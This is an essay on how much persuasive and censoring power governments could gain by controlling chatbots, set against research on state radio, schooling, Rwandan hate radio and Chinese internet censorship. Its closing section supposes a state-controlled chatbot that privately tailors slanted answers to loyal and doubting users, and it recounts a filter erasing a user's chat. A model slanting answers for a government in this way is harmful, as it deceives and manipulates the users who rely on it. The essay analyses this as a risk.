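# How much persuasive and censoring power states could gain from controlling language models

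## What would a government gain by controlling a language model, and how can it be measured?

A language model is a computer program trained on large amounts of text to produce new text. Chatbots, such as ChatGPT in the United States and DeepSeek in China, use language models to answer questions that users type. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), which argues that censors can misuse the methods developers use to make models safe, cites a Reuters survey of six countries in which the share of respondents using generative AI in a given week rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025. Looking for information was the most common use. A government that can decide what chatbots tell people therefore has some influence over what its citizens read about politics, history and the government itself.

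Controlling a chatbot would give a government the power to change what people believe and the power to keep them from knowing or saying things. Suppose a user asks how many people died when the army broke up a demonstration. If the chatbot gives a falsely low figure or dwells on the demonstrators' violence, its answer serves as propaganda, which is communication by or for a state or political movement, meant to shape beliefs or behaviour. If it refuses to answer, or to help the user write a petition about the deaths, the refusal serves as censorship. Ball and Hackemann make much the same division but call the two powers manipulation and censorship.

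Censorship can protect a government even where propaganda convinces nobody. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a classification of biased and propagandistic writing, summarises research on the gap between what people think in private and what they say in public. That gap makes it harder for discontented people to organise, because they have little way of knowing how many others feel the same. A regime's apparent support can fall quickly once news of open dissent spreads. A censor may therefore need to suppress only a few facts, chiefly that other people are objecting, and opinion surveys taken before and after the censorship might show no change.

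### How developers make a chatbot

The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. Most of what the model can later state about the world comes from this stage. Engineers filter the collection beforehand, normally to remove duplicates, personal data and junk. As Ball and Hackemann point out, a model cannot produce information missing from the collection unless someone supplies it later.

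A pretrained model only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In the most common method, people compare answers and mark the better one, a second program learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the language model until its answers score well with that program. Other methods replace the human raters with a written set of principles. Post-training shapes how the model answers, including which requests it refuses.

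Two more controls work while people use the product, without changing the model itself. The operator, the company that runs the chatbot, can put hidden instructions at the start of every conversation. An output filter, which is separate software, can block an answer before the user sees it or delete it while they are reading. In Truex's 2026 interview, *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Jennifer Pan, a Stanford scholar of political communication in China, describes what seems to have been such a filter. She was asking DeepSeek about a section of the Great Wall for visiting relatives. When the answer mentioned Mao Zedong, the whole chat disappeared, including the ticket information and opening times she wanted.

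A government can intervene at each of these stages. The resulting chatbot also differs from the media that governments already know how to handle. A newspaper prints the same page for everyone, so a rival editor can quote and answer it. A search engine returns a list, so a reader who distrusts the first link can try another. A chatbot gives one answer, in private, fitted to the question. An outsider can ask the same model the same question but cannot see what it told a particular person. *Information Access of the Oppressed* (2026), which groups chatbots with search engines and recommendation feeds as information systems, quotes a warning that such systems could present every answer in whatever form would most shift the user's political opinions.

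The same design also limits a government's reach, because a chatbot mostly responds to questions, and many people never ask it about politics. A state broadcaster can show its message to people who tuned in for the football or the weather.

### The persuasion rate

Economists have a common yardstick for the power to change minds. Studies of persuasion are hard to compare, because their methods differ and their outcomes range from votes to purchases. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, a survey of the field, therefore converted results wherever they could into a persuasion rate: the percentage of people who changed their behaviour because of a message, among those it reached who were not already convinced. The formula compares a treatment group T, which got more of the message, with a control group C, which got less:

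f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

- f is the persuasion rate, in percent.
- yT and yC are the shares of the two groups that do what the message urges, for instance vote for a certain party.
- eT and eC are the shares of the two groups that received the message.
- y0 is the share that would have done it with no message at all, which makes 1 − y0 the share still open to persuasion.

The formula follows from assuming that exposure is random and that the message converts a constant fraction, f, of the unconvinced people it reaches. The share of supporters in a group with exposure e is then y0 + e × f × (1 − y0). Subtracting one group's equation from the other's and solving for f gives the formula. The two equations also give y0, which nobody can observe directly if even the control group heard some of the message: y0 = yC − eC × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC).

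In an invented example, state television reaches 70% of people in one province and 20% in another that is otherwise similar. The governing party has 44% support in the first and 40% in the second. A 50-point difference in exposure goes with a 4-point difference in support, so going from no viewers to universal viewing would add 8 points. With 20% exposure, the second province already has a fifth of that effect, or 1.6 points. Without broadcasts, its support (y0) would be 38.4%, leaving 61.6% of people open to persuasion. So f = 100 × 0.04/0.50 × 1/0.616, or about 13%, which means the broadcasts persuaded roughly one in eight of the viewers who would not otherwise have supported the party.

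The figure can be too low or too high. Where a study did not record how many people read a message, DellaVigna and Gentzkow set eT − eC to 1, which yields a lower bound. In *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, Jun and Lee (2018) define the quantity of interest as the probability that a person acts after getting the message, given that the same person would not have acted without it. They show that the usual formula does not generally recover this probability and often overstates it. Random exposure is also a demanding assumption, because people who choose to watch state television, or to ask a state-approved chatbot about the president, probably differ from those who do not.

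Experiments with chatbots often report a different number, the percentage-point effect, which is the difference in average opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, between people who got a message and people who did not. Comparing this number with a persuasion rate doesn't show which medium is stronger, partly because a persuasion rate corrects for how many people the message reached and how many already agreed. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the example of letters urging people to vote that raise turnout by one percentage point. If only 10% of the group received a letter and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.01/(0.1 × 0.2), or 50%.

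The units differ as well. If every participant in an experiment moves from 30 to 40 on the scale, and people vote yes only above 50, the effect is ten points but the persuasion rate is zero. If they all start at 45, the same ten-point effect turns every one of them into a yes voter. DellaVigna and Gentzkow also excluded laboratory studies and areas of research based mainly on self-reported attitudes, so their rates mostly describe behavior in ordinary life. Converting one measure into the other requires knowing where people started and how their stated opinions translate into action.

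The persuasion rate does not suit censorship, because DellaVigna and Gentzkow define persuasion by a message that passes from a sender to a receiver, and censorship works by stopping messages. A more suitable measure would be the share of people who would have learned a fact or made a statement with an uncontrolled model but did not with the controlled one. Estimating this share requires a comparison group with access to the uncontrolled model, and a thorough censor removes that access. How often a model refuses a question is much easier to count, but it is a weaker measure because a refusal has very little effect on a user who can find the answer with one search.

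### What the gain depends on

A persuasion rate describes the people a message reached. What a state gains across a whole population depends on five quantities:

1. How many people the model reaches with political matter. A third of respondents using AI every week does not mean that a third of them ask it about the government. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect most people to go on consuming relatively little political news even when AI is everywhere.
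2. Whether those people have other sources. Margaret Roberts, who wrote a book on Chinese censorship and took part in the interview with Truex, sees a "re-centralization of information": a few companies own the best models and everyone goes to them, much as viewers once had a handful of television channels. China can block ChatGPT, and most people there will then use DeepSeek.
3. The effect of each exposure, whether as a persuasion rate or in points.
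4. How long the effect lasts. An opinion that drifts back within a fortnight is worth having on the eve of an election. It is worth much less to rulers who want decades of loyalty, unless they can keep repeating the message, and a chatbot in daily use would let them.
5. What opponents say in reply, and whether they can reach the same people.

A model's political influence is roughly the number of people it reaches multiplied by its effect on each person and by how long that effect lasts, so a very persuasive model that few people consult about politics changes few votes. The effect on each person also depends on the other sources they use and the opposing replies they see.

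How much power a government gains from a given shift in opinion depends on how much support it needs. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) shows this with an economic model. A ruling group wants a policy worth H to it, needs the support of half the public, and faces a cost of moving opinion that rises faster than the distance moved. If the group has no future to consider, it will close a gap in support of at most Δ, the distance at which the cost equals H. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose H is 1 and moving a share x of the public costs 25x². Then Δ is 0.2, and the group can pass a policy that starts with 30% support. If technology cuts the cost by three quarters, Δ doubles to 0.4, and the group can pass a policy that starts with 10% support.

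In Kunievsky's model, rulers who plan ahead but do not know which policy they will want next year also gain by keeping the public close to an even split, because a small push in either direction is then enough. If they alternate in power with a rival, however, an evenly split public is just as easy for the rival to win over. Each side may then prefer to push opinion far enough to one side that the other cannot easily bring it back. The model assumes that AI makes persuasion easier and examines how rulers would respond, so it is not evidence that persuasion has become easier.

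### Two starting positions

Whether it has fallen, and how far, is part of an old debate about how easily people can be persuaded. DellaVigna and Gentzkow recount that in 1922 the American journalist Walter Lippmann saw citizens as largely at the mercy of powerful persuaders. By 1960, the sociologist Joseph Klapper was summarizing the survey research of his day as showing that mass communication was more likely to reinforce people's opinions than to change them.

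AI has revived Lippmann's fear in a stronger form. In *Weaponising AI*, Olejnik (2026) predicts "unprecedented influence over human beliefs", and expects it to come more from large volumes of plausible, authoritative-sounding information than from psychological profiling. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, names personalised propaganda over years as one of four technologies that autocracies could use against their citizens, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he considers it possible that a state could take over whole countries with AI surveillance and propaganda alone, without the victims seeing a clear moment of attack. To the objection that people might learn to resist, he replies that their defences would require comparably powerful AI, which the subjects of a dictatorship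 would lack. Amodei is describing systems well beyond those of early 2026, and he allows that such takeovers may not be feasible.

Sceptics mostly accept that chatbots can persuade people in experiments. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, doubts that this carries over to real politics, because firm political views are hard to move and a message has to compete with many others to reach its audience. People in the experiments were also paid to talk to the model, but elsewhere they can avoid or discount what they dislike, as they already do with newspapers and politicians they distrust. Simon and Sacha Altay add in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that social, economic and personal circumstances influence votes more than AI-generated content does. Nyhan and colleagues also expect that lasting, large-scale change in public opinion will remain difficult.

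Part of this disagreement arises because the two sides are considering different political conditions. Simon and Altay write about elections in which parties compete and can all use the same tools. Amodei's worst case is a state with nobody left to argue against it. Pan considers both situations. She doubts that laboratory effects will survive a real campaign, but says that if people come to rely on a small number of models for their knowledge of the world, "any actor that controls those models has a lot of sway". *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, which she co-wrote, is also sceptical but makes a similar exception for states that use control over AI development to embed their preferred narratives. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* also allows that autocratic media monopolies may be better than other persuaders at changing minds.

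Of the sceptical arguments, Simon's point about distrust applies best to a monopoly, because people can discount an official source even when it is their only one. It is less clear that they would discount a chatbot that has consistently been right about their homework and tax forms.

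## How much did propaganda change minds before AI?

Governments controlled radio, television and schools long before they could control chatbots, and economists and political scientists have measured some of the effects. The main difficulty is finding a comparison group, because a government usually sends the same message to everyone, and people who choose to listen differ from people who don't. Many of the better studies therefore use chance differences in reception. A hill or extra distance from the transmitter can leave one town with only static while a similar town gets a clear signal, and researchers compare how people in the two towns voted or behaved.

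Danning (2018) points out in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* that the method shows who could listen, which is not quite the same as who did. It also misses anything a regime did to the whole country at once, and anything that spread by word of mouth from towns with a signal to towns without one. The estimates can therefore be too low or too high.

### Radio and television at elections

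Germany offers an unusually good test because control of the same radio stations passed from the Nazis' opponents to the Nazis. Until 1929 the stations broadcast mostly music, lectures and other cultural programmes. The democratic Weimar government then added political news slanted in its favour and kept the Nazis and the Communists off the air. When Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, his party took over the stations and used them for its campaign. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, calculated signal strength in more than 900 districts and compared how those districts voted over five elections. Reception had no significant effect on the Nazi vote in 1928, when radio still avoided politics, so districts with a good signal do not seem to have leaned towards or against the Nazis from the start.

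Radio reduced the Nazi vote before the party took power and raised it afterward. Adena and colleagues estimate that the Nazis, who won 18.2% of the vote in September 1930, would have won 22.3% without the government's broadcasts. In March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi radio, the party won 43.9%, and they estimate it would have won 41.0% without radio. Those 2.9 points may have given the Nazis and their nationalist allies their majority, since together they won just under 52%. But they were only about a quarter of the party's gain since the election four months earlier. During those months, the new government also arrested Communist leaders, and Nazis attacked Social Democratic meetings.

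The Nazis rose from 2.6% of the vote in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932 while the government kept them off the radio. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, nevertheless claimed in August 1933 that they could not have taken power without it. Control of broadcasting slowed an opposition movement during an economic collapse but did not come close to stopping it.

Adena and colleagues also converted their results into persuasion rates (the share of unconvinced listeners won over) and compared them with rates from other countries. For Germany, they assumed that four voters listened for each radio subscription.

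| Source | What it urged people to do | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| German radio, September 1930 | Not vote for extremist parties | 36.8% |
| German radio, March 1933 | Vote for the Nazis | 9.8% |
| NTV, Russia, 1999 | Not vote for the government's party | 65% |
| Fox News, United States, 2000 | Vote Republican | 12% |
| *Washington Post*, United States, 2005 | Vote Democratic | 20% |

The Nazi campaign has the lowest rate of the five, and Adena and colleagues give several reasons. The campaign was short, and it aimed mainly at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio. It is also easier to talk people out of voting for a party than into voting for one, because those who turn against a party can stay at home. That would help explain why the two highest rates are for messages against somebody.

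The Fox News figure comes from *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007), which compared American towns whose cable companies had added the conservative channel by 2000 with towns whose companies had not. The Republican share of the vote rose by only 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in the towns that got it. Fox News was about as persuasive per viewer as Nazi radio was per listener, at least during those five weeks of radio, but it changed far fewer votes because far fewer people were watching. Much of what a government gains from taking over a country's main medium may come from reaching a larger audience.

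A government also gains support by silencing opposing media, and the Russian channel NTV gives some idea of how much. In 1999 NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and about three quarters of the population could receive it. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2009) compared areas with and without NTV at that year's parliamentary election. The version published in 2011 found that access to NTV cut the vote of the government's party by 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3. People who watched NTV were more likely to vote for the opposition, even after accounting for how they had intended to vote a month earlier. The 8.9 points are therefore a rough estimate of what the government could gain by silencing the last dissenting broadcaster. Gazprom, the state-controlled gas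 company, took over NTV in 2001.

The effect was smaller among people who knew more about politics or had other sources of news, and larger among pensioners, who watched more television. We would expect both patterns if a channel is powerful because people hear nothing else. But foreign broadcasts do not always weaken a regime. Danning's review of broadcast studies includes one by Crabtree and colleagues (2015), which found no link between access to West German television and protests in East Germany.

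### Audiences that already disagree

Germany had no real elections in the later 1930s, so Adena and colleagues measured other behaviour for those years. They counted the Jews deported from each city before 1942, when most deportations began with a denunciation by a neighbour, and the antisemitic letters that readers sent to *Der Stürmer*, a Nazi newspaper. Cities with a radio signal one standard deviation stronger (a typical amount of variation between cities) had 21% more deportations and sent 22% more letters. Signal strength had no significant effect on attacks on synagogues in November 1938, possibly because party officials organised them.

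The effect of radio differed sharply between cities. In cities where the population had massacred Jews during the Black Death of 1348–1350, it was 2.6 to 3.8 times the average. In cities that had a Jewish community at the time but no massacre, a stronger signal instead went with 28% fewer deportations and 45% fewer letters. Adena and colleagues explain that people who know a broadcast is false draw conclusions about the government that sent it, and may then be less willing to help that government or more willing to hide its victims.

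A massacre six centuries earlier is a very indirect measure of what people thought in 1937. Adena and colleagues also used a more recent measure, the 1924 vote for a far-right party, and got partly similar results. Radio again had more effect where that vote had been high, and typically had none in the quarter of places where it had been lowest. The finding that propaganda fails with an unreceptive audience is therefore better supported than the finding that it backfires.

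Propaganda has backfired in other countries too. *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (Peisakhin and Rozenas, 2018) studied Ukrainian villages and towns near the Russian border, some of which picked up Russian television by accident while their neighbours did not. In the 2014 elections, just after Russia annexed Crimea, the broadcasts moved voters in places that had previously supported pro-Russian candidates further in that direction. Voters who already disliked Russia either did not change or moved away from it. According to Peisakhin and Rozenas, the broadcasts still raised the pro-Russian vote substantially on average, because the border region already leaned towards Russia. In a mostly hostile region, the same programmes might have reduced the pro-Russian vote. Danning's review also mentions Croatian villages where good reception of Serbian radio was associated with more support for extreme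 nationalist parties, the opposite of what a Serbian broadcaster would want.

Peisakhin and Rozenas found in survey data that Russian television changed attitudes, beyond bringing existing supporters to the polls. But making supporters more favorable and opponents more hostile is of limited use to a government that needs the support of the whole country. It is more useful to a government that needs a committed minority, or that already has a majority and wants to keep it.

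### Schools

The largest lasting effect of propaganda in this literature is on children. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) used surveys from 1996 and 2006 in which about 5,300 Germans from 264 towns and cities answered seven questions about Jews. The paper defined committed antisemites as people who chose one of the two most extreme answers, on a seven-point scale, to three of these questions, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world. About 4% of all respondents met this definition, compared with about 10% of those born in the 1930s, who were between 6 and 15 years old when the war ended and between 57 and 76 when surveyed. After adjusting for education and other characteristics, people born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely than everyone else to be committed antisemites.

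People born in the 1920s, who had spent more of their youth under the Nazis, also held more hostile views on average. The share of committed antisemites was higher among women born in that decade, but not among men. Voigtländer and Voth suspect that the most fanatical young men had volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died in the war. In support, they show that fewer men of that generation survived in places with more antisemitic activity.

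Like radio, schooling worked better where people already half believed the message. To measure earlier antisemitism, Voigtländer and Voth used the votes that openly antisemitic parties had won between 1890 and 1912. They estimate that where those parties had won ten percentage points more of the vote, the share of committed antisemites was about 4.4 points higher among people born in the 1930s, but only 0.4 points higher in other generations. Even where the parties had won no votes, the estimated share was about four points higher in the 1930s generation than in the others. Some of those places had no antisemitic candidate, so they were not necessarily free of prejudice. Still, schooling apparently could work without a receptive audience, which radio seems to have needed.

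Voigtländer and Voth attribute the extra antisemitism of the 1930s generation to schools partly by elimination. The number of radios, cinema seats and party members per head varied from town to town, but none of these predicted it. Nazi lessons and the Hitler Youth were the same everywhere, which makes them the most likely cause but also means there are no unexposed children to compare. A childhood of bombing and defeat could in principle have shaped this generation's views too, although it is hard to see why the effect would have been largest in places that voted for antisemites in the 1890s.

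Between 2004 and 2010, the Chinese government introduced new textbooks in different provinces in different years, with the stated aim of shaping pupils' political views. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni et al., 2017) surveyed around 2,000 students at Peking University and compared those who had just missed the new textbooks with those who had just received them. Students taught from the new books thought better of China's system of government and were more sceptical of free markets. Their views on democracy also shifted, but evidence that they behaved differently was mixed. They were among the best-educated young people in China and not obviously gullible, though they may also have been unusually good at absorbing the views a textbook was meant to teach.

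### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

In Rwanda, the question is whether radio led people to kill. Hutu hardliners launched Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a semi-private station, in 1993. It became the country's most popular station, and in 1994 it broadcast calls to exterminate the Tutsi minority. At least 500,000 people died in about a hundred days. Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations force in Rwanda, compared the radio to the voice of God.

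Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how much the radio station RTLM, which called for killing, increased participation in the 1994 Rwandan genocide. He compared villages with better and worse reception, which varied more or less at random because hills blocked the signal. He measured participation by the number of people local courts later prosecuted in each village, over 500,000 in all. Participation was 12–13% higher where RTLM coverage was one standard deviation higher. Coverage by another station, which did not call for killing, made no difference. He attributes about 51,000 perpetrators nationwide, or roughly 10% of the total, to RTLM.

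Much of this effect was indirect. About 22,000 of the 51,000 were militia members or their accomplices. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that only 6,000 of them joined because of broadcasts in their own village. The other 16,000 joined because villages nearby had reception, probably because the station won over a few local leaders who then recruited in person.

Political scientist Scott Straus thinks that radio's role in the Rwandan genocide has been exaggerated. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, a condensed version of a 2007 article, he argues that RTLM probably did not reach large parts of the country where killings took place. Areas with presumably better reception did not consistently turn violent earlier. In the surviving transcripts, the most inflammatory broadcasts date largely from mid-May onwards, when most of the victims were already dead. Straus also surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators,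 and none named radio as the most important reason they took part. Most said that a group of men or an official had come to their house or the bar and told them to join. When asked directly whether radio had led them to take part, 85% said no and 15% said yes.

Convicted men have reasons to say that somebody made them do it, and few people can say accurately what influenced them. Still, the two accounts are closer than they look. Straus argues against the belief that radio drove the genocide, and Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate of 10% does not support that belief either. Straus's 15% is, if anything, a little higher. Both describe a station that influenced a small number of violent people, who then influenced others face to face. Straus's later restatement, *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), still holds that the effects were real but marginal and dependent on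 circumstances.

Danning doubts even the 10%. About 34% of Rwandan households owned a radio in 1991, but by Yanagizawa-Drott's data only about 20% of the population had reception, so many people must have been listening somewhere other than at home. Farmers in nearby countries carried radios to the fields, and one Rwandan militiaman sat on the roof of his shop to hear RTLM, then climbed down to tell his neighbours. Danning also found that the statistical model predicted participation at least as well without radio when tested on villages not used to fit it. Nyseth Brehm found no significant link between radio and participation when she analysed the data by commune, a larger unit than the village.

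These objections make the exact figure less certain but don't show that it is too high. Errors in measuring who listened are usually more likely to obscure a real effect than to create a false one, unless the errors are correlated with the violence for some other reason. Danning suggests that where families chose to build their houses could create such a correlation. An influence responsible for a tenth of the violence would also be easy to miss in a test of overall prediction, or on a less detailed map.

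### Why election campaigns do so little

Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, estimate that advertising and personal contact by American political campaigns have an average effect of about zero on which candidate people choose, though campaigning would seem a far easier task than any of the cases above. They combined 49 field experiments, nine of them their own, in which campaigns randomly chose which voters would get letters, phone calls, visits or advertisements. Contact long before a general election sometimes changed which candidate people preferred, but the change had usually disappeared by election day. Exceptions were rare, such as when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign worked hard to find the voters who would object to it.

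A letter from a campaign did nothing while five weeks of Nazi radio added nearly three points, partly because the studies made different comparisons. In Kalla and Broockman's experiments, both groups of voters had already lived through months of news and advertising from two well-funded parties, and one group then got a little more. The estimate describes the effect of that addition, not what would happen if one party owned every channel. The Russian study compared hearing one opposition broadcaster with hearing none, and the difference was large.

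The voters were also harder to persuade. In an American general election, most people know which party they support, and they get most of the information they want from the party names on the ballot. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns had more effect in primaries and in votes on single issues, where voters can't choose by party. German voters between 1928 and 1933, by contrast, were abandoning old parties in large numbers. A government trying to shape opinion on a new subject, such as a treaty or a little-known foreign leader, is in a position closer to that of a primary campaign than a general election campaign.

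Adena and colleagues conclude that one month of Nazi broadcasting undid the effect of nearly four years of pro-government news. Years of slanted radio had apparently not made adult listeners loyal enough to resist a change of message. The beliefs that children learned in school, however, lasted for half a century after the regime fell. School may have had a more lasting effect because it continues for years, because attendance is compulsory, or because young children have few earlier opinions that conflict with what they are taught. The German evidence cannot separate these explanations, but the Chinese students were in their teens when they got the new textbooks, which suggests that schooling can still shape beliefs after age ten.

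Trust in the source also seems to matter. Rwanda's government already had a national station, Radio Rwanda, but listeners were suspicious of it. RTLM offered popular music, gossip and phone-in shows, and people saw it as a credible source of news. Survey data from Russia show a similar pattern. *How biased media generate support for the ruling authorities* uses a representative sample of Russians to study what links people's past votes for the authorities to their current ratings of them. Whether people found openly biased news credible was a strong link, while how often they saw it was not a significant one. These data can't establish which caused which, since people who like a government have a reason to believe its news. But they do suggest that showing people more propaganda achieves little if they don't believe it.

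### Are people hard to fool?

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier generalizes from results like these, arguing that people are much less gullible than most of us suppose. He reasons that if listeners had regularly been harmed by believing what others told them, they would have stopped listening, and human communication could not have evolved. So people must have some way of filtering what they hear, which he calls open vigilance. They compare a claim with what they already believe, and if it doesn't fit, they want a good argument, or a speaker with a record of being right and no motive to deceive them. A surprising claim from a distant politician who has an obvious interest and gives no argument fails all these checks.

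On this view, propaganda that seems to work mostly tells people what they already think or gives them an excuse for what they already wanted to do. Danning, citing an earlier article by Mercier, also says recent research shows that propaganda is much less effective than policymakers have assumed.

The radio results mostly support his view. If people check claims against their own beliefs, antisemitic broadcasts should increase denunciations where listeners already agreed, and have no effect or reduce them where listeners did not. This is what happened in German cities, and Ukrainian viewers responded similarly. In Rwanda, most killers responded to people they knew, face to face.

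The pro-government news of 1930 fits less well with the idea that propaganda works only on people who are ready to believe it. It persuaded more than a third of the listeners it could have persuaded, although it came from an official source with an obvious interest. Many of them may already have half suspected that the Nazis were dangerous, but one can give this kind of explanation after almost any propaganda succeeds. It is hard to prove wrong unless researchers measure opinion before the message arrives, as Adena and colleagues did with earlier votes.

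Schooling is a more serious problem for the theory. Vigilance requires earlier beliefs or another source to check a claim against, and a child in a Nazi classroom had little of either. Voigtländer and Voth quote a former member of the Hitler Youth who thought that those born into Nazism had no chance unless their parents were brave enough to resist. Mercier could answer that trusting a teacher is normally sensible, because teachers are right about arithmetic and spelling. This seems true, but the regime exploited that reasonable trust to teach children falsehoods.

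Vigilance is therefore weaker protection against a long monopoly than against a single campaign. Adults reject what contradicts their existing beliefs, but a state that controls schools for a generation supplies many of those beliefs. Voigtländer and Voth found that in the places where indoctrination had been most effective, antisemitism was still higher than a town's older voting record would predict, even among people born long after the war. People who were children in the 1930s had presumably passed some of it on.

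Violence may also weaken the defence. Danning notes that in a war even a sceptical listener may act on a warning that the neighbours are about to attack, because wrongly ignoring it would be so dangerous. People can also act on a broadcast without believing any of it, if they learn from it what the authorities will now allow.

### What propaganda does when few people believe it

Many governments put out propaganda so crude that it can hardly be meant to persuade. *Propaganda as Signaling* (Huang 2015) suggests that it is meant to show strength. A government that can fill every newspaper and classroom with slogans, and make people sit through them, must have a lot of money and control. Citizens who find the slogans ridiculous can still draw that conclusion and decide that protest would be hopeless. In Huang's survey of Chinese college students, those with more exposure to the state's political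 teaching were not more satisfied with the government, but they thought it better able to keep control and were less willing to take part in dissent.

Showing strength this way can also make people resent the government. In *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018), Huang ran experiments in which Chinese respondents read heavy-handed official messages. The messages lowered their opinion of the regime but also made them less willing to protest, an effect that a study measuring only approval would miss. Such propaganda can therefore deter protest now while causing resentment that may matter later, when the government looks weaker.

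Huang's result seems to conflict with the Chinese textbook study, in which teaching did change opinions. The textbooks had been newly written to be convincing, and Cantoni and colleagues could compare pupils who got them with pupils who did not. Huang's first study compares students who reported more exposure with students who reported less, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. It also seems quite possible that a well-made lesson persuades people while a slogan on a banner only intimidates them.

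Anton Shirikov's *Rethinking Propaganda* (2024) proposes a third purpose, which is to keep the loyalty of people who already support the government. Drawing on survey experiments in Russia, he argues that state media win trust by affirming what their audience believes. Government supporters judge the news accurate because it agrees with them, and so come to trust the outlet. This trust helps the state even if nobody changes their mind, because loyal citizens who trust state television have less reason to look elsewhere and are more likely to believe it about events on which they have no opinion yet. Shirikov's argument would also explain the Russian survey result, in which belief in the news mattered and the amount of news did not.

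Finally, people who hear a public message know that others have heard it too, which matters to anyone who would join an attack or a demonstration only if others did. Straus found some evidence of this in Rwanda. Some of the men he surveyed said that the broadcasts were meant for local officials, and he concludes that the radio mainly informed listeners about who held power and what those in power wanted. In the German study, Adena and colleagues credit radio with 58% of the people who joined the Nazi party in the first months after the party took over the stations. Some of these people were surely converts, but others may have joined simply because they learned from the radio which side had won.

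Coordination cannot fully explain the effects of propaganda in Germany, however. If Nazi broadcasts had only told people that they could now harm Jews without punishment, denunciations should have risen or stayed the same, even among people who did not want to harm Jews. But denunciations fell in some cities, and Adena and colleagues argue that the broadcasts must therefore also have changed what listeners thought, though not in the direction Goebbels wanted.

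### What a private answer could do

A chatbot is well suited to affirming beliefs because it answers each user separately. Russian television had to show the same programme to every Ukrainian who could receive it, so it pleased viewers who supported Russia but annoyed those who opposed it. A chatbot could agree warmly with a loyal user and answer a doubter much more cautiously, which would keep most of the gain and avoid much of the backlash. The risk for the government is that the two users could compare answers and notice the difference.

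A language model's private answers could also influence many people through a few who act on them and recruit others, as RTLM's broadcasts seem to have done with local leaders. The recruits wouldn't need to have seen the answers themselves.

Showing strength is harder because the user has to notice the control. A slant that passes for ordinary information might persuade users, but it cannot intimidate them. An open refusal to discuss a protest can intimidate them, and so can an answer that disappears from the screen, as Pan's did. The user learns that the state is interfering in the conversation and can guess that it treats other people who ask the same way. Going by Huang's findings, this may discourage dissent but also make the government less popular. A government therefore has to choose, on each subject, between hiding its control and using it to intimidate people.

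Chatbots are worst at creating shared expectations. People who hear a speech on the only radio station know that their neighbours heard it too, but someone who reads a chatbot's answer on a phone doesn't know whether anyone else got the same one. The more closely the answer is tailored to that person, the less they can infer about what others were told. A government that wants everyone to know that everyone else has heard its message would still do better with a broadcast.

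Textbooks are the closest precedent for a large effect. A chatbot that a ministry of education built into lessons would reach people young, talk to them for years and be right about nearly everything they could check. Its answers would not be very private, because pupils would know that their classmates were learning the same things for the same exam.

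## How well did censorship keep people from knowing things?

Propaganda works better on people who have nothing to check it against, so governments also try to keep other information from them. Researchers have studied this most closely in China, which runs the world's largest internet censorship system. People have always been able to get around it. A VPN (virtual private network), which routes a user's traffic through a computer abroad, gets past the "Great Firewall" that blocks foreign websites. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) reports that in the mid-2010s such tools were free or cost up to $25 a month, and no law explicitly regulated them. Yet only about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly paid for one.

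Roberts (2018) argues in *Censored* that censorship can be very effective even when it is easy to get around, though many observers expected such a system to fail.

### Fear, friction and flooding

New Books Network's *Margaret E. Roberts, "Censored"* summarises the three methods of censorship Roberts describes: fear, friction and flooding. Fear means threatening to punish people who spread or read something. Friction means making information take more time or money to reach, for instance by blocking a website that people can still open with a VPN. Flooding means publishing a lot of other material to distract people or dilute what they find. Determined people can still get the information despite friction and flooding, but most people are busy and not very interested in politics, so a little extra time or expense is enough to stop them.

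Friction also has the advantage that people may not notice it. According to China Books Review's *Behind the Great Firewall*, Roberts found that only 30% of Chinese internet users knew the firewall existed, and 5% had got past it. Fear works only if people know about the threat, and the threat shows them which subjects the government worries about. Roberts also found that people whose posts were censored were more likely to go on posting about the same topic.

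In the Asia Experts Forum interview *Molly Roberts on Censored*, Roberts says the government aims fear at journalists and opinion leaders. Ordinary users mostly encounter friction and flooding, which make them less aware of censorship and still let the government learn what people are complaining about. Chen and Yang note that the authorities also leave some of the cheaper VPNs alone for most of the year, presumably because businesses need them, but cut them off during the annual session of the national legislature.

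An evasive answer from a chatbot works much like friction, since the user could look elsewhere but may not think it worth the trouble.

### What students did with an open internet

The best evidence on friction comes from an experiment that removed it by giving students a free VPN. In November 2015, Chen and Yang recruited about 1,800 undergraduates at two universities in Beijing, one of them considered the most liberal in China. They set aside the 331 who already used a VPN or something similar. Of the rest, they gave a random two thirds a fast VPN for 18 months. They also encouraged a random two thirds to read foreign news. Encouragement had almost no effect on students without a VPN.

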